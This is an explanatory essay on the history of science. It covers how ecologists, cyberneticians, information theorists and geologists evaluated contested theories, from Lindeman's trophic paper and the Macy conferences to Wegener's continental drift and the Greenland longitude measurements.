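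The paper became a foundation of ecosystem research, and ecologists credit it as the source of the "ten percent law", a rule of thumb for how much energy passes from one level to the next. Welch himself added a section on the subject to the 1952 edition of his textbook. He still called it largely hypothetical but allowed that some of the conclusions seemed to have "certain validity".

Juday was right that one lake could not support such broad claims. But the referees were wrong to treat this as a reason not to print them, because other people could test the claims by measuring other lakes. Geophysicists made a similar mistake two decades later with Lawrence Morley's paper on the magnetism of the sea floor. Still, the decision to print Lindeman's paper depended heavily on who was editing. Park supported theory and had once taught at Johns Hopkins, where Pearl worked. An editor who shared Welch's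 views could have rejected the paper just as sincerely. Nobody has counted the theoretical essays that editors printed on similar grounds and readers then forgot.

### What keeps animal numbers in check?

A. J. Nicholson, an entomologist in Australia, argued in 1933, partly on logical grounds, that animal populations are in balance. If an insect multiplies tenfold every summer and frost kills 90 per cent every winter, its numbers stay level, but only by coincidence. If the frost kills 89 per cent, the population grows by a tenth every year without limit, and if it kills 91 per cent, the population dwindles to nothing. Something must therefore kill a larger share, or reduce births, when the insects are crowded. Ecologists came to call such causes density-dependent.

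Two other Australians, H. G. Andrewartha and Charles Birch, disagreed in *The Distribution and Abundance of Animals* (1954). They thought weather and a shortage of time suitable for breeding usually kept numbers down well before crowding mattered. They wrote that claims about density-dependent factors in natural populations were "neither theory nor hypothesis but dogma".

Both sides had good data. Nicholson gave caged sheep blowflies a fixed ration of food, and their numbers rose and fell repeatedly as crowding took effect. Andrewartha and his colleague James Davidson counted thrips, tiny insects that live in flowers, on roses in Adelaide over many years and found that weather accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the yearly peak. Nicholson could object that this explained why numbers changed but not why they stayed within bounds. His opponents could object that a fixed ration in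 a cage guarantees crowding, so the experiment could not show whether wild insects are crowded. More data of either kind would not have settled the dispute, because neither side accepted the other's kind of evidence as a test.

The two sides met in 1957 at a symposium at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, where Egerton describes the argument as "highly charged and personal". A. Milne, a British entomologist who took a position between them, complained of ill-defined terms and conflicting theories. Mathematics did not settle the argument. Nicholson had worked out his theory with a physicist, V. A. Bailey, and the ecologist Kenneth Watt later judged that their conclusions followed correctly from their assumptions, but that the assumptions left out too much biology.

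In 1961 the American ecologist Frederick Smith reanalysed the thrips counts that Andrewartha had used to argue that weather controlled the population. He used a test that both sides could understand, checking whether the population grew more slowly in the months after it had been large, and found that it did. This did not make Nicholson right about every species, and fifty years later Peter Price and his colleagues concluded that "population is regulated at some times, and not at others".

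## How did cyberneticians judge work that crossed disciplines?

Nicholson and his opponents could not agree on a test for theories of animal numbers, but they were all biologists and could follow one another's arguments. The founders of cybernetics in the 1940s were mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists, along with one lake ecologist, G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who had defended Lindeman's paper. Few of them could check the others' work in detail.

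In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the cyberneticians' common subject, control and communication in animals and machines, after the Greek word for a steersman. Its central idea is feedback. Suppose a ship is 10 degrees to the right of its course. The steersman compares the heading with the course, turns the wheel, then looks again and corrects whatever error remains. If each correction is k times the error, the next error is (1 − k) times the last one. The table gives the error in degrees, with negative numbers for errors to the left.

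| Look | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Third | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Fourth | 1.25 | −1.25 | −33.75 |

If k is between 0 and 2, the ship settles on its course, though it weaves on the way if k is above 1. If k is above 2, each swing is wider than the last. In practice, a steersman often overcorrects because a ship responds slowly, so he is still reacting to an error that an earlier turn of the wheel has already begun to fix.

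According to *Reintroducing Wiener* in Technology and Society, Wiener learned about feedback from the engineer Julian Bigelow in 1941, then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to connect it with the nervous system. An anti-aircraft gun that overcorrects swings back and forth, much as the hand of a patient with cerebellar damage shakes more and more widely as it reaches for a glass. Such a similarity might be a discovery or a coincidence, and people who could check the equations usually lacked the medical knowledge to assess the patient.

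### Invitation and interruption

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity in New York, brought cyberneticians together for ten conferences between 1946 and 1953. It ran similar series on subjects such as blood clotting and ageing. Frank Fremont-Smith, who led the programme, called each group "an experiment", according to the American Society for Cybernetics. A core group attended every conference and invited a few guests. Wikipedia's *Macy conferences* describes the meetings as conversations about research still in progress.

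Anyone could interrupt a speaker at the cyberneticians' meetings, and most people did. Pias's *Cybernetics* reprints the table of contents for the 1949 meeting, which lists only four people as giving talks. The talks and the arguments about them take up about 130 pages.

From that meeting onwards the foundation published transcripts, so outsiders could read the objections as well as the claims. Many of the objections were about words. When the British physicist Donald MacKay presented a paper on information in 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon remarked that the word "information" was perhaps "causing more trouble in this connection than it is worth". Others were about evidence. According to the historian Steve Heims, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie had to defend the idea of unconscious processes to physiologists and mathematicians who wanted a kind of evidence he could not supply.

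The physiologist Ralph Gerard made the most general complaint in 1950. He thought the group had begun by treating its comparisons between brains and computers as guesses and had slipped into stating them as facts, without any new evidence. This was easy to do. When Shannon showed the group a maze-solving machine and explained that it could get stuck in a loop, the others soon called this a neurosis. The joke itself was harmless, but Kubie's theory of real neuroses also relied on circular processes, and the machine's behavior was not evidence for that theory.

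Interrupting speakers could expose a vague term, but it gave the group no way to settle anything. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson recalled in 1976 that the psychologist Kurt Lewin had gone away thinking that feedback meant telling a group afterwards what had happened to it. The History of Anthropology Review reports that they thought he had introduced the word incorrectly. At the last conference, Warren McCulloch, the neurophysiologist who chaired the series, listed what the members had agreed on. His *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* takes up seven pages, and he thought the most notable agreement was that they had come to know one another better and learned to fight fairly.

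This standard may be unfair, because the American Society for Cybernetics finds little evidence that the participants, even the regular ones, were consciously trying to build a new field together. If their aim was to hear about one another's work, they achieved it.

### A club without professors

British researchers had a smaller and more exclusive group. Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* describes how John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital in London, founded it in 1949 as a dining club. He wanted people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and he barred professors because juniors would not argue freely in front of them. Members who became professors were supposed to resign. The club had 21 members, including Alan Turing, and held 37 known meetings, usually in a hospital basement with food and beer.

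Early on, each member of the Ratio Club had up to 25 minutes to describe his own work and then took questions from the others. Bates set the order of speakers using a table of random numbers. The zoologist John Pringle wanted a mathematician in the club "to keep everyone in check", which is how Turing came to join. Bates warned members not to use "personal weight" in discussion. McCulloch's reputation didn't help him much as a guest either. He gave the opening talk, a popular lecture he had been giving since 1946, and almost everyone was disappointed.

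Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who built one of the best-known cybernetic machines, faced the club's questions several times. In 1950 he tried to work out how much information it takes to specify a machine, and therefore how much an animal's genes must contain. Thomas Gold, a physicist then working on hearing, answered that once the machinery for producing an organism exists, a single bit of information can set off the most complicated result. Ashby recorded the defeat in his journal. Two years later he argued that a machine could outplay its designer at chess by drawing on random processes. The psychologist William Hick denied that random processes could be a source of information, and they continued the argument in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, where others could judge it.

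The Ratio Club also listened to ideas that sounded odd. Gold thought that the inner ear uses feedback to amplify sound, and he remembered the club as the only group at the time that understood him. Researchers accepted that the ear actively amplifies sound about thirty years later, after David Kemp recorded faint sounds coming from healthy ears. Members also debated telepathy on at least two evenings.

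Outsiders could not check the Ratio Club's conclusions because it kept no detailed records. *The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) contrasts the club, which influenced others through its members, with the Macy conferences, which did so through published transcripts. Many of the club's members became eminent, and the survivors remembered the meetings fondly. But Bates had picked people who were already exceptional, so their later success is weak evidence that the discussions improved their work. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow provides better evidence because he could say what he had learned. Bates sent him Shannon's papers on information theory with his invitation, other members taught him the theory, and he used it in his research on vision for decades.

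### Machines as proof

A mathematician and a psychiatrist might not accept each other's arguments, but both could see whether a machine worked. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had used the term "synthetic method" for testing an idea about the nervous system by building a physical model of it.

Ashby had a theory of how a brain could adapt without anyone designing the right connections in advance. An animal has to keep certain quantities, such as its body temperature, within limits. Ashby proposed that when one of them goes out of bounds, the system keeps changing its own connections at random until every quantity is back within its limits. He called such a system "ultrastable". In 1947 Hick told him that he was "not entirely happy" with the claim that random changes would eventually produce stability. Ashby admitted that he had no rigorous proof, though he had little doubt that the claim was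 true in practice.

In March 1948 Ross Ashby successfully tested the homeostat, a machine of four linked units that the University of Illinois Archives call the first mechanical demonstration of ultrastability. Each unit had a pivoting magnet and sent the other units a current proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. These currents turned the other magnets, which changed the currents their units sent back. Depending on the settings, the four magnets either came to rest near the centre or pushed one another further and further away.

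If a magnet went too far, a second feedback loop moved a switch to a new position, which changed the unit's settings to values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If the magnets still went out of bounds, the switch moved again. The switches stopped when the machine reached a stable combination, because no magnet then crossed its limit. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations. To demonstrate the machine, Ashby reversed a connection by hand. The magnets swung out, the switches moved through several positions, and the machine settled again with settings that nobody had chosen.

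Ashby's machine answered part of Hick's objection by showing that random switching can restore stability in at least one real system. In 1946, Turing had suggested that Ashby simulate his theory on the computer Turing was designing rather than build a special machine. Other laboratories could have copied a program more easily, but the first version of that computer did not run until 1950.

The homeostat gave much weaker evidence about brains. When Ashby showed it at the 1952 Macy conference, Bigelow asked how finding a stable state by chance resembled learning. He said the machine might be a beautiful replica of something, but nobody could tell of what. Ashby could answer that the machine, like an animal that has learned, behaves differently after it finds a stable state. But each new search replaces the old settings, so a homeostat returned to earlier conditions has to search again from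 scratch, whereas a rat returned to a familiar maze usually does better than the first time.

The homeostat was also very small. Suppose, for simplicity, that a random change has an even chance of making any one unit stable, and that all the units must be stable at once. With four units, one combination in 16 works, and a machine that tries one a second will need about 16 seconds. With a hundred units, one combination in 2¹⁰⁰ works, and the search would take more than 10²² years. Ashby knew about this problem and argued that a brain must consist of many parts that adapt more or less separately. He began a larger machine, DAMS, to study how randomly connected components behave, but he never developed it far enough to demonstrate his theory, and it is much less famous than the homeostat.

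Grey Walter, who studied the brain's electrical activity in Bristol, built wheeled robots he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors and a circuit equivalent to two nerve cells. A tortoise could explore a room, get round obstacles and find its way to a lit hutch to recharge its battery. In front of a mirror it flickered and jigged, and Walter wrote that this behaviour in an animal might pass as evidence of "some degree of self-awareness".

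The tortoise's circuit explains its dance in front of a mirror without any need for self-awareness. The tortoise carried a small lamp, which went out whenever its light sensor detected a bright enough light. In front of a mirror, the sensor detected the lamp's reflection, so the lamp went out. The reflection then vanished, so the lamp came on again. Walter's robots therefore prove that complicated behaviour need not have a complicated cause. For the same reason, they cannot show what causes similar behaviour in an animal.

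Another club member, the physiologist Patrick Merton, turned a cybernetic idea into a testable hypothesis. In 1953 he proposed that the brain moves a muscle by setting a target length, and that a reflex loop then contracts the muscle to that length. If so, sensors in the muscle should become active before it contracts. Around 1970 the Swedish physiologist Åke Vallbo recorded from the nerves of human volunteers and found that the sensors became active afterwards. Merton's idea was wrong, but physiologists learned more from it about how people move than they could have from a machine that merely moved in a lifelike way.

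### A target that researchers could prove

Information theory developed alongside cybernetics, and at first many of the same people worked on both. Its founding paper, Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, appeared in 1948, the same year as Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Shannon's paper defined the basic problem of communication as reproducing in one place, exactly or approximately, a message chosen in another, regardless of what the message means.

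His most surprising result concerns noisy channels. Imagine a line that carries only 0s and 1s and gets one digit in ten wrong. The obvious remedy is to repeat each digit. If the sender transmits each one three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, errors fall from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, but the message takes three times as long. Getting below one error in a million this way takes 23 transmissions of each digit. It looks as if a nearly perfect message must be extremely slow.

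Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, which for this line is about 0.53 binary digits of message for each digit sent. At any speed below the capacity, some code can make errors as rare as the sender likes if it encodes the message in long enough blocks, but no code can do this at speeds above the capacity. The same line could therefore carry a message with less than one error in a million by sending only two digits for each digit of the message, instead of 23. Shannon's proof shows that randomly chosen codes do well on average, so at least one good code must exist, but it gives no method for finding a practical one.

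This gave researchers a shared problem of the kind Kuhn thought a mature science needs. An engineer with a new code could calculate how far it fell short of the limit, and a rival in another country would get the same figure, whereas Ashby had no such way to calculate how close the homeostat was to a brain. However, Kline (2004), in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?*, notes that communications engineers, the main audience for the theory, were sceptical at first and did not apply it successfully to space and computer communications until the late 1960s.

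### Where should the field stop?

Information theory had a theorem, but people still disagreed about what the field was. According to Kline, an American camp mostly used the term for Shannon's work, while a British camp also included theories of scientific measurement. Papers at a 1955 London symposium ranged from physics to psychology and the mechanical translation of languages. David Slepian of Bell Laboratories reported that the best definition of the field he could get was "the sort of material on this program".

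Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had encouraged wider uses of information theory in a popular essay that suggested it also applied to meaning. Robert Fano, an engineer at MIT, told a colleague in 1953 that he was "leading a private fight" against unjustified uses of the theory. In December 1955 Louis De Rosa, who chaired the American engineers' group on information theory, asked in its journal whether members should extend their interests to management, biology and psychology or keep to communication by radio and wire.

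Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, wrote that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He thought many of its ideas would prove useful in other fields, but that applying them took more than "translating words to a new domain". If people sometimes behave like ideal decoders, that is an experimental fact, and he wanted researchers to test it in many situations. He also asked his colleagues to publish fewer and better papers.

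Hick had already done the kind of work Shannon wanted. He measured how long people take to choose among several alternatives and found that the time rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, as Shannon's measure of information does when the alternatives are equally likely. Each doubling of the number of alternatives therefore adds roughly the same delay. Psychologists could repeat the experiment whatever they thought of information theory, and they still cite the result as Hick's law.

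Wiener disagreed with Shannon in the same journal in June 1956. Monoskop's *Information theory* quotes his plea for a return to "the general statistical concept of communication". He objected to making the measure of information "the single dominant idea of all". This was reasonable, since his own wartime work on prediction and on separating signals from noise was also sound mathematics, and a field that kept only Shannon's measure would lose it. But a broad field needs some way to tell sound applications from loose ones, and Wiener himself had applied the idea loosely. In a popular book of 1950, he treated the amount of information in a message as its amount of meaning, a step Shannon had ruled out.

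Peter Elias ridiculed some of the work that applied information theory to other fields. Gallager (2008), in *Peter Elias*, calls him probably the most important early researcher in information theory after Shannon. In *Two Famous Papers*, Elias (1958) described two kinds of paper that he said different authors kept writing. In one, called "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion", an engineer or physicist points out that psychology and information theory use similar words and leaves psychologists to fill in the details. Elias suggested that the writer instead find a competent psychologist and spend several years learning from him.

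The other paper, which has a very long technical title, replaces a hard problem with an unrelated easier one, solves the easier one with great skill, and shows that in every useful case the answer agrees with results that Wiener and others had published years before. Elias was therefore attacking empty rigour as well as loose analogy. Someone who knew only the mathematics might have approved the second paper, because nothing in it is false.

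Gatekeeping like this can also shut out good work. Calvin Mooers, who claimed to have coined the term "information retrieval", used Shannon's ideas to design codes for finding documents. Before the 1955 symposium, an MIT organiser called him "doubtless something of a nut", though the British had asked for him and the symposium published his paper. Fano praised his work as a good practical use of the theory, and competing companies later built his ideas into their own systems. By 1973 the field's boundary had moved so far that Pierce, in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged most of the papers published through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work and put most of Wiener's *Cybernetics* outside the field.

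Kline concludes that researchers ended these disputes by assigning each meaning of "information" to its own field, without agreeing on what information is. Plant ecologists did much the same in 1935, when they reserved different words for the units of different schools. This worked better for information theorists because those who kept the name also had a problem they could keep working on.

### Why cybernetics dispersed

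Information theorists seem to have guarded their field more closely than most cyberneticians did. Engineers had a professional group and a journal for information theory by 1953, whereas the American Society for Cybernetics began only in 1964. By then, according to a review of Kline's later book in Technology and Society, many people could see that the word "cybernetics" was overused, and many applications in biology and sociology had disappointed. The Ratio Club was very strict about whom it admitted, but it did not become a discipline either. Ashby wanted to turn it into an open scientific society, and the members resisted because they liked the informality. By late 1951 half of them were missing meetings, mainly because of the cost and time of travelling to London. The club stopped in 1955 and left no journal or students of its own to carry on its work.

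Information theory wasn't strict from the start either. Members of the Ratio Club wrote 14 of the 22 full papers in the first issue of the field's journal in 1953. Shannon and Elias wrote their editorials after several years of loose growth, and they could appeal to theorems that readers already accepted. A cybernetics journal editor who wanted to reject a paper comparing a city to a brain would have had no similar set of accepted results to cite.

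Money also mattered, but mostly later. The Macy series ended in 1953. In 1958 Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the transcripts, opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois with an Air Force grant, as *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world* recounts. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct link to a military purpose, and the laboratory closed in the mid-1970s. This helps explain why cybernetics did not recover in the United States, but not why the field was already in trouble by 1964 or why information theory, which also depended on military money, remained cohesive.

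The lack of a shared problem explains more. The 28 topics Ashby drew up for the Ratio Club in 1950 included noise in the brain, optical illusions, communication among insects, extra-sensory perception, and how to reorganise the Civil Service so as to "improve it cybernetically". Progress on one would not have helped with most of the others, and someone who solved one had no reason to think the rest of the group could judge the solution. Barlow took his results to people who studied vision, Merton to physiologists, and the engineer John Westcott to control engineers. Those fields already had tests that their members accepted, so the most successful cyberneticians had the most reason to leave.

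The ideas of cybernetics became ordinary in a dozen other fields. Cyberneticians could call this a success, since their field did not fail in the way a refuted theory does. In the preface to a later edition of his book, Wiener wrote that its ideas had become so familiar that he risked seeming "trite and commonplace". In *The Cybernetics Moment*, Kline says the language of information, feedback and control transformed the way scientists talk.

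How much credit cybernetics deserves is harder to say. Engineers had a mathematical theory of feedback before the war, and Bates himself wrote in 1952 that these ideas had been common knowledge among biologists who worked with engineers during the war. Some of these ideas would have spread without Wiener's book or the Macy conferences. Terms also spread more easily than the methods that make them useful. Control engineers can use feedback theory to calculate when a system will become unstable, but most people today use "feedback" in Lewin's sense of telling others how they did.

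## How was continental drift judged before the evidence converged?

Geologists could read one another's maps and check one another's fossils, an advantage over cyberneticians, but they still disagreed for half a century about whether the continents had moved. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued in lectures in January 1912 that they had. In 1915, on sick leave from the war, he expanded the argument into a book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, which he revised three times before he died in Greenland in 1930.

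### Wegener's evidence

Most nineteenth-century geologists thought that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, and that mountains were wrinkles in its crust. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess added that whole regions of land had collapsed to become ocean floor. This explained why rocks in South America, Africa and India contain similar fossils, since plants and animals could once have crossed the vanished land. Oreskes's *Continental Drift* lists three discoveries that undermined the theory. Folded rocks in the Alps implied far more shrinking than cooling could produce. Radioactivity heats the Earth from inside. Gravity measurements showed that continents are lighter than the layer beneath them and float in it, a principle called isostasy, so a continent could not simply sink.

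Wegener accepted both the fossil evidence that the continents had once been joined and the argument from isostasy that the land between them could not have sunk, so he concluded that they must have moved apart. He proposed that they had formed a single mass, Pangaea, which began to break up in the Cretaceous period. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and some mountain belts and rock formations seem to continue from one side of the Atlantic to the other. Drift could also explain why ice sheets once covered parts of Africa that are now subtropical. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper, whose edges might match by accident, though it is much harder to explain lines of print that continue across the tear as a coincidence.

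### The New York symposium

The American Association of Petroleum Geologists discussed continental drift in New York on 15 November 1926. Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, a Dutch geologist who worked for an American oil company and favoured drift, organised the discussion and edited a volume of papers that appeared in 1928. The volume is not a reliable guide to who spoke. According to *American Intransigence* (2007), it only "purported to be papers given at New York" but mattered much more than the meeting.

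Krill's *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (2011) reprints the abstracts of all the papers in the volume. Krill openly sides with Wegener, but the abstracts show that the fourteen authors were more divided than the volume's reputation suggests. Van der Gracht, Wegener and the American geologist Frank Taylor argued for drift, and John Joly of Dublin and G. A. F. Molengraaff of Delft were sympathetic. J. W. Gregory of Glasgow and Joseph Singewald of Johns Hopkins took positions in between. The other seven, all Americans, argued against Wegener, though van der Gracht noted that most of his critics did not rule out some kind of drift.

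Even Charles Schuchert of Yale, the most influential critic, accepted that South America and Africa shared striking features, including glacial deposits, fossil plants, lava plateaus and the small reptile *Mesosaurus*. But he calculated that continents once joined should share 50 to 75 per cent of their fossil species, and he found about 5 per cent. He also failed to find most of Africa's common Permian reptiles in South America.

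Other critics found Wegener careless. Edward Berry, a palaeontologist at Johns Hopkins, said that many of Wegener's dates for rocks were wrong. Rollin Chamberlin of Chicago cited a comparison that found the rocks on the two shores of the Atlantic did not match. The British geologist Philip Lake had complained in 1922 that Wegener rotated Newfoundland about 30 degrees to make its mountains line up with Europe's.

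Chester Longwell of Yale made a clever objection to the argument from matching coastlines. He showed that Australia fits neatly into the Arabian Sea, between Africa and India, where nobody thought it had ever been. This fit serves as a control, since it shows how closely coastlines can match by chance. But Longwell admitted that nothing except shape connected Australia with that place. His map therefore weakened the argument from coastlines but not the argument from geological features that continue from one continent to another.

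Bailey Willis of Stanford argued that any force strong enough to crumple mountains on the Pacific side of the Americas would have broken up the Atlantic side, so its coastline should no longer match the one across the ocean. Chamberlin and David White asked why Pangaea had lasted through most of the Earth's history and then split so late. Van der Gracht answered that an earlier Atlantic had probably opened and closed long before, pushing up the old mountains now found on both sides. Geologists now accept that this ocean existed and call it Iapetus.

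Longwell wrote of continental drift that geologists "insist on testing this hypothesis with exceptional severity" because accepting it would mean giving up theories that had become almost part of the science. Such severity is reasonable if the old theories are well supported, but it was much less so here because contraction theory had just collapsed.

### The charge of advocacy

Lake wrote that Wegener was "not seeking truth" but "advocating a cause". Willis thought Wegener's book read as if "written by an advocate rather than by an impartial investigator". Singewald said that Wegener had set out to prove his theory instead of testing it.

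This was a serious charge to American geologists. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1889), Rollin Chamberlin's father, T. C. Chamberlin, warned that researchers who hold a single hypothesis grow fond of it and stop noticing evidence against it. He advised them to develop several at once. A geologist who found *Mesosaurus* fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, for example, would list drift, a sunken land bridge and migration by another route, then look for evidence to distinguish between them. According to Oreskes, Americans linked this method to democracy and saw Wegener's approach as autocratic because he began with one grand idea and looked for support.

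Wegener began with the idea of drift, and Wegmann (1948), in *Geological Tests of the Hypothesis of Continental Drift in the Arctic Regions*, found that Wegener's followers did the same, assuming that the continents had drifted and then fitting the pieces together. Different authors placed the same Greenland fjord in positions nearly 1,300 kilometres apart, and one author used two positions in the same book. Wegmann compared them to someone who finds part of a fish's body and a fish's tail and assumes that both came from the same fish.

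But Wegener also told his critics how to refute him. Several geologists had reported glacial deposits of Carboniferous or Permian age in the United States, including one near Boston. Wegener's reconstruction placed some of these sites only 10 to 20 degrees from the equator at that time. In the 1928 volume he wrote that if the deposits were truly glacial they flatly contradicted him, and he asked American geologists to investigate. According to Krill, later work showed that none of them recorded glaciation of that age.

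Some of the critics behaved like advocates themselves. Schuchert quoted Reginald Daly of Harvard as saying that nobody had found the force that moved the continents. He left out that Daly had praised the theory just before this passage and proposed a force of his own just after it. Schuchert also repeated Lake's claim that two mountain ranges missed each other by 1,200 miles when the continents were rejoined, although his own test on a globe had shown a gap of no more than 350.

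The method of multiple working hypotheses, applied consistently, would have kept drift under consideration, as van der Gracht asked. In 1932 Schuchert and Willis instead explained the fossils shared by separate continents by narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, that had risen across the oceans and later sunk. Many American geologists accepted this explanation, although Oreskes points out that the only evidence for the strips was the fossils they were meant to explain.

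### Missing mechanism, American habits or weak evidence?

Oreskes rejects the usual textbook account, in which geologists dismissed drift because Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. Researchers proposed and debated several mechanisms in the 1920s, and American opposition continued after the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed the one that earth scientists now accept. Geologists had also accepted other movements they could not explain. Van der Gracht recalled that the Swiss geologist Albert Heim had led the opposition to the idea that huge sheets of rock had slid over one another in the Alps, but was then convinced by the facts, even though the mechanism remained almost as mysterious as before.

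Oreskes gives two more reasons besides the preferred method. One concerns isostasy, which had two versions. In the nineteenth century George Airy had explained mountains as light rock floating in denser rock, held up by deep roots. In his version, a plateau 4 kilometres above its surroundings, with rock of density 2.8 floating in rock of density 3.3, needs a root about 22 kilometres deep. John Pratt's rival version had no root. A column of rock that is 100 kilometres tall elsewhere is 104 kilometres tall under the plateau, and its rock is about 4 per cent less dense.

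American surveyors had used Pratt's version of isostasy to predict gravity across the United States very accurately. Colliding continents would thicken the crust, as in Airy's version, so drift seemed to contradict a method that worked. William Bowie, one of the surveyors, wrote against Wegener in the 1928 volume on continental drift.

The other reason geologists resisted drift was the rule that they should interpret the past by what happens now. They routinely inferred ancient climates from fossils by assuming that tropical places had always had tropical animals. If moving continents had rearranged the world's climates, this assumption might fail.

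Frankel's *The Continental Drift Controversy* gives more weight to the scientific arguments. In his account, each side raised real difficulties for the other, and supporters of drift could not resolve theirs until the 1960s. One of their difficulties was explaining what force moved the continents. Wegener had suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes continents towards the equator and that tides drag them west, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both forces were far too weak.

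Much of the argument depended on whether the rock under the continents could flow. If it behaves like pitch, which slowly spreads under its own weight, a tiny force acting for millions of years can move a continent. If it behaves like brick, the force has to exceed the rock's strength, however long it acts. Bowie asked why, if the material under the oceans had no strength, it produced violent earthquakes and kept its steep relief. But Scandinavia was still rising after losing the weight of its ice sheet, which showed that the rock below could flow. Holmes argued that the same rock could be rigid under the sudden shock of an earthquake and yield to slow pressure.

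Jeffreys was right about Wegener's forces, but this did not show that the continents had stayed still. He eventually argued that physics ruled out convection as well, and in 1969 he still complained of "biased propaganda" for drift.

Flaws in the evidence and American scientific habits can both help explain the resistance to continental drift. The flaws explain why a careful geologist anywhere could withhold judgement, and two of the theory's critics, Lake and Jeffreys, were British. American habits better explain why so many Americans called the theory unscientific and would not work on it, even though they had the same evidence as the Europeans.

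### Measuring Greenland

Wegener thought one great advantage of his theory over its rivals was that astronomers could test it directly. He believed that Greenland had separated from Europe very recently by geological standards and should still be moving by metres a year.

An observer finds longitude by comparing local time, which comes from the stars, with the time at Greenwich. An error of one second shifts the calculated position by about 464 metres at the equator and by about 124 metres at Sabine Island in East Greenland, because the circles of latitude shrink towards the pole. The early expeditions had no wireless, so they worked out Greenwich time from the position of the moon.

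| Years | Place | Source of Greenwich time | Apparent westward movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–1870 | East Greenland | Moon | 9 m a year |
| 1870–1907 | East Greenland | Moon | 32 m a year |
| 1922–1927 | West Greenland | Wireless | about 36 m a year |
| 1927–1936 | West Greenland | Wireless | practically none |

J. P. Koch, who made the 1907 measurement and worked out the first two rates, admitted that the rates did not agree very well. His own error may have been about 370 metres (three seconds), while the shift he found since 1870 was about 1,200 metres (nearly ten seconds). Salomon-Calvi's *Epeirophorese. Teil II. Geodätische Beweise* (1931) printed a letter from the German geodesist Ernst Kohlschütter, who thought that the older measurements could be several times less accurate than Koch's. An error of nine seconds in 1870 would by itself explain almost all of the shift.

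The wireless measurements looked much better. The Danish surveyors Jensen and Gabel-Jørgensen observed from the same spot in 1922 and 1927, and their longitudes differed by 0.9 seconds of time, or about 180 metres. But Jensen had timed the stars by eye, perhaps calling out to an assistant, whereas Gabel-Jørgensen used an instrument designed to remove the observer's reaction time. Astronomers had long known that two people timing the same star usually differ by 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and one famous pair had differed by a second. Lange and Baldwin had studied this kind of delay in psychology. Nobody seems to have had Jensen and Gabel-Jørgensen time the same stars side by side, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the observers. Kohlschütter still thought it very likely that Greenland had moved.

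In 1936, Danish surveyors repeated the 1927 longitude measurement on the same pillar with a first-class instrument and got practically the same result. At 36 metres a year, the pillar should have moved 324 metres, or about 1.6 seconds of time in longitude. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (1939) reports that Niels Erik Nørlund, who directed the Danish survey, concluded that Wegener had "overrated" the accuracy of the old observations.

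Plates move at an average of 3 to 10 centimetres a year, according to Oreskes. At 3 centimetres a year, the pillar would have moved 27 centimetres between 1927 and 1936, changing its longitude by 0.0014 seconds. The average error of the 1927 measurement alone was about 0.008 seconds, so even the best instruments of the time could not have detected the movement in nine years. The early observers, whose errors were hundreds of metres, could not have detected it either.

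The test worked well as quality control. Wegener made a risky prediction, and others who checked it with better equipment caught his mistake. Yet the continents do drift, and only his speed was wrong, by a factor of several hundred. Salomon-Calvi, who supported drift, had declared beforehand that finding a change in longitude would prove the theory but that finding none would not count against it. He turned out to be right that finding none would not disprove drift, but accepting only favourable results can just as easily keep a false theory alive.

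### What kept the idea alive

Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, gave drift better geological support than Wegener could. In 1927 he published a detailed comparison of South America and South Africa. Because he had examined both, the similarities did not depend on two geologists describing their rocks in the same way. Schuchert drew on this work for the resemblances he conceded, but then announced a "crushing blow" against drift, a deep trough of old sediments in Brazil that seemed to have no continuation in Africa. According to Krill, geologists later found that it does continue there. Du Toit's *Our Wandering Continents*, published in 1937, had little effect in North America.

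Holmes came to accept continental drift by studying the Earth's heat. In 1927 he offered a paper to the *American Journal of Science*, but Schuchert, an editor there, declined it. Holmes told Longwell that he could "see no alternative at all to continental drift" and had reached this view despite a strong prejudice against it. His paper appeared in 1931 in the journal of Glasgow's geological society.

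Holmes supposed that the layer beneath the crust was only one seven-hundredth as radioactive as ordinary basalt, an estimate he thought was almost certainly too low. Even so, the layer would produce about 24 times as much heat each year as all the world's volcanoes release. He calculated that removing this heat would require a third of the ocean floor to sink and be replaced every 200 million years. Slow currents in the hot rock could do this and would carry the continents along. Oreskes says geologists widely read and cited his papers, whereas Krill thinks most North American geologists never saw the full paper. Nobody could yet observe the currents, so Holmes had shown that drift was possible but not that it had happened. He was right about the process but underestimated its speed, since no ocean floor today is older than about 180 million years.

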